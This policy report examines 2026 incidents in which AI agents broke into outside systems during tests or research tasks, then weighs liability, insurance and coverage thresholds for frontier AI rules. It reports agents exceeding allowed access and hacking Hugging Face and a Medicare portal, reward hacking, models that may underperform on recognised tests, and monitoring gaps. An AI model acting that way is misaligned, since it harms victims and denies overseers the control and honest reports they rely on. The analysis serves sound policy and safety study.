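Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found all three incidents. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without the review.

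### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

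OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and testing runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

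Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The press was reporting the breach by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

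Prime Minister Anthony Albanese commissioned a rapid review by government agencies. On 10 November he published its 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release the review itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

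Australia's plan for mandatory AI incident reporting is less settled than the headlines implied. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" it. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

It is also unclear whether the breach was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but it also says there was no police investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered the question.

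### How long discovery and disclosure took

The table below shows the time from the first break-in to when the developer discovered it, and from that discovery to each disclosure. For Hugging Face, the count starts with the 11 July attack on its production servers and excludes earlier warning signs.

| Case | Stage of development | Immediate cause | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to telling the victim | Days from discovery to public disclosure |
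|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Testing of an unreleased model | Model behaviour, missing monitoring | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Testing in a contractor's environment | Misconfigured test, missing monitoring, and model behaviour in some runs | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3 | 6 |
| Medicare portal | Internal research task | Model behaviour, without the usual safeguards | Up to 54 | At least 29 | About 43 |

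Companies usually took longer to discover an incident than to disclose it. Even in the Medicare case, where OpenAI was slow to tell anyone, up to 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email passed before the company knew about the break-in. A reporting deadline can't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident.

In all three cases the models also lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. Testers often leave these off to find out what a model can do. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce how often its agents attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A law that applied only when a company released a model would therefore have missed the most dangerous period in each case.

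### Haste, missing rules or neither

Haste probably contributed most to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it took a compromised system offline, although its staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and the agents' message board in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. If OpenAI had waited another week and read the agents' messages, it might well have prevented the intrusion.

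OpenAI believes that monitoring would also have prevented the incident. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because it is for the system as of August, when OpenAI had already used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors.

Neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's report mentions a rival or a launch date as a reason for skipping a precaution. The companies would have little reason to disclose competitive pressure, but an ordinary misjudgement would look much the same to outsiders. The evidence fits two other explanations better. OpenAI's technical report says its controls reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time, which suggests that the agents had become better at hacking than the precautions allowed for. The decision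 to let the test continue in June also resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

Anthropic's incidents would probably have happened even if AI development had been slower. Two organisations misunderstood each other about a network setting, which happens in slow industries too. Nobody checked the setting between April and July, which is harder to excuse. A rule requiring developers to confirm that a hacking test is isolated before they start it would have taken little effort to follow and might have prevented all three break-ins. A general law on frontier AI would have prevented them only if it led to that check.

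In the Medicare case, the lack of a reporting rule mattered mainly after the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If companies had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. It is much less clear why the agent broke in. OpenAI has called the incident unintentional, and nothing in the published correspondence ties it to a deadline.

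Disclosure can also prevent accidents at other companies. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its search, which it began only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure two days earlier. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May what its staff were seeing, Anthropic might have found its April break-ins about eight weeks sooner. This may be the best argument from these cases that the lack of rules raised the risk, although it depends on what a rule would have required OpenAI to share.

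The cheating in these incidents would have appeared at any pace of development. For at least a decade, AI systems have found unintended ways to score well. In an early example that OpenAI uses, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled the course collecting the same rewards instead of finishing the race. That did no harm because the agent could only steer a boat. Slower development would still have given OpenAI more time to improve how it isolated and monitored its agents before they could hack well enough to get out.

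### Limits of the evidence

No developer of comparable models works under a strict permission system, so nobody can compare accident rates with and without one. Anyone judging what a rule would have prevented has to read each case and imagine a different decision, which is easier in hindsight.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that had the accidents. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI set the period the outside investigators studied, 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June. Anthropic said it could initially release only one transcript, to protect the affected organisations. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the agents' behaviour, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

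A rise in reported incidents doesn't show that accidents are becoming more common. Anthropic and OpenAI found the later cases by searching old records, and two of the victims in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing. Companies that search harder for incidents will look more dangerous than those that don't. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern."

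Even Anthropic's unusually precise figures are hard to turn into a reliable rate. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from the same test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so one careless choice of name could double or halve the rate.

### Warning shot or growing pains

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the same kind of misalignment in a more capable system could be catastrophic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the term and expects other developers' models, including openly available ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

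Good evidence supports a milder reading. The agents stole some data and credentials, but there is no sign that they meant to destroy anything. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and notes that Claude gained access with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Better security on the victims' side would have helped, as Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience implies.

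The companies also changed their practices without waiting for a law. OpenAI paused some training and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The two readings differ mainly over what will happen as models improve. In Anthropic's cases, the newest model was the only one that stopped by itself, which might mean better models will be safer. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three models in three different situations. OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite, because complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model.

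Huang and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control help separate what happened from what people fear. The Hugging Face agents pursued a goal that nobody had intended and could do harm in the process. They could also carry on for days, but largely because nobody was watching closely. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its alarm went off and took its first containment measures the next day. The incident was a failure of monitoring rather than a full loss of control, and it would have become far more serious if the agents had been able to resist being stopped.

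The companies' self-correction is less reassuring because it came late. OpenAI saw forbidden behaviour in May and June, but made its largest changes only after its agents broke into another company. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. The milder reading is right about the damage, but it depends on the next accident also being small enough to learn from.

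## Whether company commitments and liability are enough

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their precautions after the break-ins of 2026, although no law required them to. Legislators therefore first have to decide whether developers need rules that apply before an accident happens. The main alternatives are for companies to promise to take precautions, for courts to make them pay for the harm they cause, or for private bodies to certify them in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

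### Company safety frameworks

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties precautions to what a model can do. The developer tests each new model against a threshold set in the framework, such as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before continuing to train it. Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had reached the company's threshold for such weapons, so it added filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

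A developer that adopts a safety framework sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and can change the framework. Early versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, whatever rivals did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

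Anthropic's reasoning may well be right, but it leaves the pledge weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut precautions. A company that waits alone bears the whole cost of waiting, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is about $3.5 billion a month. Anthropic would still owe about $10 billion during a three-month pause in training, though it could use many of the computers to serve existing customers. Its rivals would keep training, so much of the risk would remain.

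The companies acknowledge the problem. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing." In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before proceeding, but it allows for the principles to change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that laboratories cannot address the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. By November 2026, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft of a binding federal law, the law firm Baker Botts reported in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

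### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains similar promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

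The Accord's first layer calls on companies to stop their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in ways nobody intended, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the Accord names no common auditor or standard test, so each company can choose its own. If a board committee ignored an auditor's warning, no agency could use the Accord to make it act. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

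A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, compared the Accord with CFIUS's agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the negotiator points out that the Accord states what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. A government lawyer would strike out that wording because nobody can prove a breach of it. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 were more detailed, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

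The Accord may still have some legal effect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already matter in US courts, which judge negligence by what is reasonable. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. A victim's lawyer could similarly cite the Accord as evidence that reasonable developers monitor their agents. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is also investigating several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that falsely claimed to have outside audits might face a case for deception.

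### Liability with and without fault

Contracts can settle who pays when an AI system harms the developer's own customers. Outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that a runaway agent shuts down, depend on liability law. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that contracts cannot settle who pays for harm to outsiders, because outsiders never signed one.

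Under a fault-based rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would apply such a rule to hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. The main question at trial would probably be whether it was reasonable to run the test without the monitoring software that OpenAI already had.

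Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose an extra test costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The test would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so it is worth running. If the law requires fault, a developer that skips the test pays only if victims can show that a reasonable company would have run it, and victims outside the company may not know that the test was possible. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the accident either way, so it expects to save money by running the test. It also has a reason to delay a model whose risks it cannot reduce, whereas courts deciding fault would rarely consider whether the company should have built the model at all.

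In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill that US states could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, drafted by Tsalidis (2026), would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could add up over 12 months. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them, which could then seek a share from the others. Businesses that merely use the model would be exempt.

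The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which it compares with blasting and storing explosives, activities that stay dangerous even when people take care. The strict liability bill requires no proof of a defect, whereas the institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), treats models as products and lists factors for deciding whether one is defective. The strict liability bill covers development and training as well as release, so it would apply to an agent that escaped during a test. But none of the 2026 break-ins appears to have come near its thresholds, so it would have left those cases to existing law.

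*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) argues against relying on lawsuits to govern AI development. Ball, a policy researcher, expects that judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. Only about half of the money awarded in US injury lawsuits goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball mainly objects to holding developers liable for what their customers do. He compares developers to telephone companies, which victims of telephone fraud cannot sue, and argues that intelligence has even more uses than a telephone.

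The objection is much weaker for accidents. Ball agrees that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Ball and the Future of Life Institute therefore disagree mainly about misuse, and a legislator could adopt strict liability for loss of control without settling that dispute.

### Harm larger than the company

Any liability rule has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If p is the chance of an accident, H the harm and W the company's worth, then

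expected harm = p × H, but expected payment = p × min(H, W)

If an accident has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected loss to society is $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $15 billion. If spending $20 billion would halve the probability of the accident, it would cut society's expected loss by $50 billion but the company's by only $7.5 billion, so the company would have no financial reason to spend the money. A precaution that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

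A smaller developer has even less at stake. If it were worth $10 billion, its expected loss from the same accident would be $100 million. The $15 billion figure for the larger company is probably too high, because much of that company's value consists of future profits that a catastrophe would wipe out, leaving less for victims to collect. The Common Dreams article argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which no one could do if a catastrophe killed a large part of humanity.

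Criminal penalties are one way around the limit, since executives can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. Murphy presents prison as a purpose of the Hawley-Murphy bill. But prosecutors would have to prove that someone was at fault, so the problem of evidence remains.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested another way, which is for courts to add punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose ten smaller accidents happen for every $10 trillion catastrophe, so the chance of a smaller one is 10%. To make up the missing $85 billion, a court would have to award $850 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident. The company could pay that, but US courts would be very unlikely to order it. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a break-in that cost its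 victim $10 million would normally lead to less than $100 million in punitive damages.

### Compulsory insurance

The Future of Life Institute's bill does not require developers to carry insurance. If a law required it and an insurer could cover the whole $10 trillion, the premium would be at least $100 billion. The developer would pay for the full risk before any accident and could lower the premium by proving that its models were safer. Car insurance has worked somewhat like this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recounts that Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927 and that insurers later funded the crash tests that shaped vehicle design.

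No insurer could pay $10 trillion, however. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover in total, or 0.003% of that sum. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and many ordinary insurers are getting permission to exclude AI. Insurers do not know how often losses will occur or how large they could be, and they cannot see how a company uses and controls its models. A fault in one widely used model could also cause thousands of claims at once, whereas car crashes are mostly independent. A law requiring full cover would amount to a ban on development, because nobody sells such cover.

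Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that this lets victims receive money quickly but does not reduce the possible harm. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal scheme like this for the largest AI losses. The scheme would help victims but could weaken deterrence. If a developer's liability stopped at $20 billion, its expected liability would be only $200 million of the $100 billion expected loss.

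The government could charge developers for the risk it took over, but it would then need officials to inspect models and estimate how dangerous they were, which is most of what a regulator would do. Smaller compulsory insurance policies might still be useful, because an insurer with money at stake would want to see a developer's safeguards. They would work best for ordinary accidents, where insurers can learn from past claims, since there are no such claims for a full loss of control.

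### Private bodies that compete for members

Ball instead proposes a system of private regulators. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could join one or none. Each body would audit its members every year and certify those that met its standards. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others cause by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if their body withdrew it for non-compliance.

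Ball expects competition to keep costs down and produce better oversight methods, such as AI agents that monitor developers continuously. A single government agency would probably be slower to try such methods. Without them, yearly audits look too infrequent for the rate of progress METR has measured.

The protection does not cover loss of control. If an agent escaped during internal use, its developer would face the same lawsuits as it does today and could still pay no more than its assets were worth. A private body could require its members to have safeguards against escape, and Ball includes research on controlling models among the precautions that governance should encourage. But under the proposal, each body would largely set its own standards. In a mixed case, such as a criminal's agent that spreads further because of a flaw, a court would have to decide how much of the damage counted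 as misuse.

Developers might also choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection of every developer it had certified. A major accident caused by one developer could therefore cost the others their protection, so each would have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

Whether this works depends on how likely developers think revocation is. Suppose lax standards save a developer $200 million a year and protection from lawsuits is worth $1 billion. If the chance of revocation is 10%, the expected loss from joining the lax body is $100 million, less than the developer saves. At 30%, the expected loss is $300 million, and joining no longer makes financial sense. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a body's license if most of the industry belonged to it, since that would expose all those companies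 to lawsuits at once. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers to certify, each body would have a strong reason to keep its clients happy. Ball proposes limits on staff with industry ties, but developers would still pay the bodies' fees.

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over catastrophes, including those not caused by misuse, if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill's thresholds include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable at similar thresholds.

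### Which harms each alternative can deter

The three alternatives differ most in how they deal with harm that a company could not pay for.

| Type of harm | Voluntary commitments | Liability | Private governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited accidents, such as the 2026 break-ins | Can prevent those that cheap precautions would stop | Deters them if victims discover the harm and can trace it | Helps if the body's standards cover testing and internal use |
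| Misuse by customers | Depends on each company's safeguards | Deters carelessness, but may make developers pay for acts they could not prevent | Deters it through standards, while removing most of the threat of lawsuits |
| Large accidents that the company could pay for | Weak when precautions mean losing ground to rivals | Strong under strict liability, weaker if victims must prove fault | Leaves liability in place and may add standards |
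| Catastrophes that exceed the company's worth | Weak, for the same reason | Deters only in part, and not at all if nobody is left to sue | Depends on whether the body requires safeguards against loss of control |

For the first three types, a legislator could reasonably start with strict liability for accidents and a duty to tell victims, then see whether more is needed. Courts can correct mistakes as cases arise, and the companies have enough money to pay. For catastrophes whose damage exceeds a company's worth, waiting for the first case could be disastrous, and the developer has too little at stake to take every precaution worthwhile for society. The argument for rules that apply before an accident is strongest here, though people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such catastrophes unlikely, can reasonably find even that argument weak.

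## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

Rules that apply before an accident have to identify the developers and models that could cause one. If legislators set the threshold too low, a university with a harmless model has to do the same paperwork as OpenAI, but setting it too high may exempt a dangerous model. They can base the threshold on training compute, company size or measured capability, and apply the duties to single models or to the developer as a whole.

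### Four tests for coverage

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Several US texts use 10^26, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's SB 1047 and SB 53. President Trump revoked the executive order, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

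The main advantage of training compute is that developers know the figure early. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that they have to reserve computers well before a large training run. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they expect it to.

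Company size is even easier to check. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. This would spare start-ups, and companies change more slowly than models. Spending is probably a better test than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory could build a dangerous model before it has anything to sell.

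A test based on measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous whether it cost $1 billion or $1 million. The AI Act uses capability as a backup test. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

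When rules cover the developer as a whole, they apply to everything a company does at the frontier once it meets the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, where one lapse can make a safe product dangerous overnight, than like drug makers, whose products rarely become riskier after they leave the factory. A law aimed only at models would not cover a company that let a rival state steal a secret training method, or that failed to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems. It would also have to define when an altered model becomes a new one. A company-wide rule can avoid that question by requiring regular reports on all the company's models.

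A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They have no good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. A law could also combine the tests, for example by covering the whole of any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations.

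### Estimating training compute

The EU guidelines allow two methods, which BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes as tracking the use of the chips and counting operations from the model's architecture. For an ordinary language model, the usual rule of thumb for the second method is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

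Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half the US threshold.

The chip method should give a similar answer. Suppose a company has 16,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed on average. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the same training would take about 69 days. If a developer's two estimates were far apart, a regulator would have a reason to ask why.

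Adding up the computation used to develop a model is easier than deciding which computation to include. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The total is above 10^26 only if the operations used to generate the data count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs, models that keep learning after release, and a new model whose efficient design came from an older model that the law covered. If US states answered these questions differently, the same model could fall under the law in one state but not in another.

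### How a compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will, after t years, need

C / g^t

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, they give these results:

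| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

After two years at the highest rate, a company with 64 of the chips described above could do the training in about 13 days.

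The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Barnett cites both Ho and colleagues (2024) and Scher (2025). Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had fallen about threefold a year. Scher's estimate, at the top of the range, is based on how quickly the compute needed to match older models' benchmark scores falls, so it also includes gains from reinforcement learning, better data and learning from the answers of larger models. It could be too high if developers tune small models to do well on benchmarks.

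How fast smaller developers catch up matters most for a threshold, because the danger is that one of them will reach a capability that only the leaders had before. This is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously, though a rate of 60 times a year may not last for two years.

Spending thresholds become less effective over time in the same way. Training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years if efficiency tripled each year, and less than $300,000 if it increased 60-fold each year. A $1 billion threshold would still cover the leading companies, but not others that had caught up to the leaders' current level.

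A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies will cross it with models far behind the frontier, and a regulator with few experts will have to spread them across more companies. To prevent this, SB 1047 would have covered only models that also cost at least $100 million in computing to train, but that would have excluded all cheaper models, including dangerous ones.

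### What training compute leaves out

A model can also become more capable after its training ends. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly did not cover it. A law could try to count the compute used at run time, but that amount depends on how much a customer will pay for each answer.

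Training compute is also the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or a thousand. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were more dangerous together than any one alone, because they could share discoveries.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is another gap. The EU partly closes it by adding the large model's compute to the small one's, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This works well if the same company trained both models, but a company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

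Later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) is harder to cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU guidelines only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's open models for under $200. At $2 an hour for one of the chips above, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a twenty-thousandth of the EU's threshold for modifications. The EU rule makes sense for the many companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it is unlikely to catch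 dangerous changes.

### Capability thresholds

Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps and wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds, but he gives no values for them.

An agency would have to decide whether one dangerous ability is enough to bring a system under the rules. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) defines full AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A law that applied only to that combination would miss an agent that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else. Toh and Jain would instead put a system in the strictest tier indicated by any one of their criteria. One criterion is a five-level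 scale of autonomy, from answering prompts to acquiring resources and creating other agents. Their approach would cover the hacking agent and seems better for preventing accidents.

Measuring capability is much harder than counting operations. Tests stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them, as METR found with its time-horizon tasks. Results can also be too uncertain to use for a legal threshold. If a law covered models with a time horizon above 10 hours, nobody could say with much confidence whether it applied to Claude Opus 4.6, because METR's estimate of 12 hours has a wide margin of error.

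A model that recognises a test might also perform below its real ability, which would keep its developer outside the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

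Because of these faults, capability works poorly as the only test, but it is a good way to catch models that the other tests miss. Toh and Jain recommend covering every model above a set level of training compute, whatever its test results. A model below that level could still be covered if it proved dangerous.

### Perplexity as a measure

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure that comes from pretraining and does not depend on a particular set of tasks. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens

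log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.22, so the log-perplexity is 3.22/4, or about 0.80. The perplexity, for which lower values are better, is e^0.80, or about 2.2. This means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

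OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own values, measured on its internal code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The last column below converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
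| Future models that Pachocki expects to have further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that major new abilities have appeared as the number fell. A perplexity threshold also has an advantage over a training compute threshold, because one set at 0.76 still applies if a developer finds a way to reach that level with a tenth of the compute.

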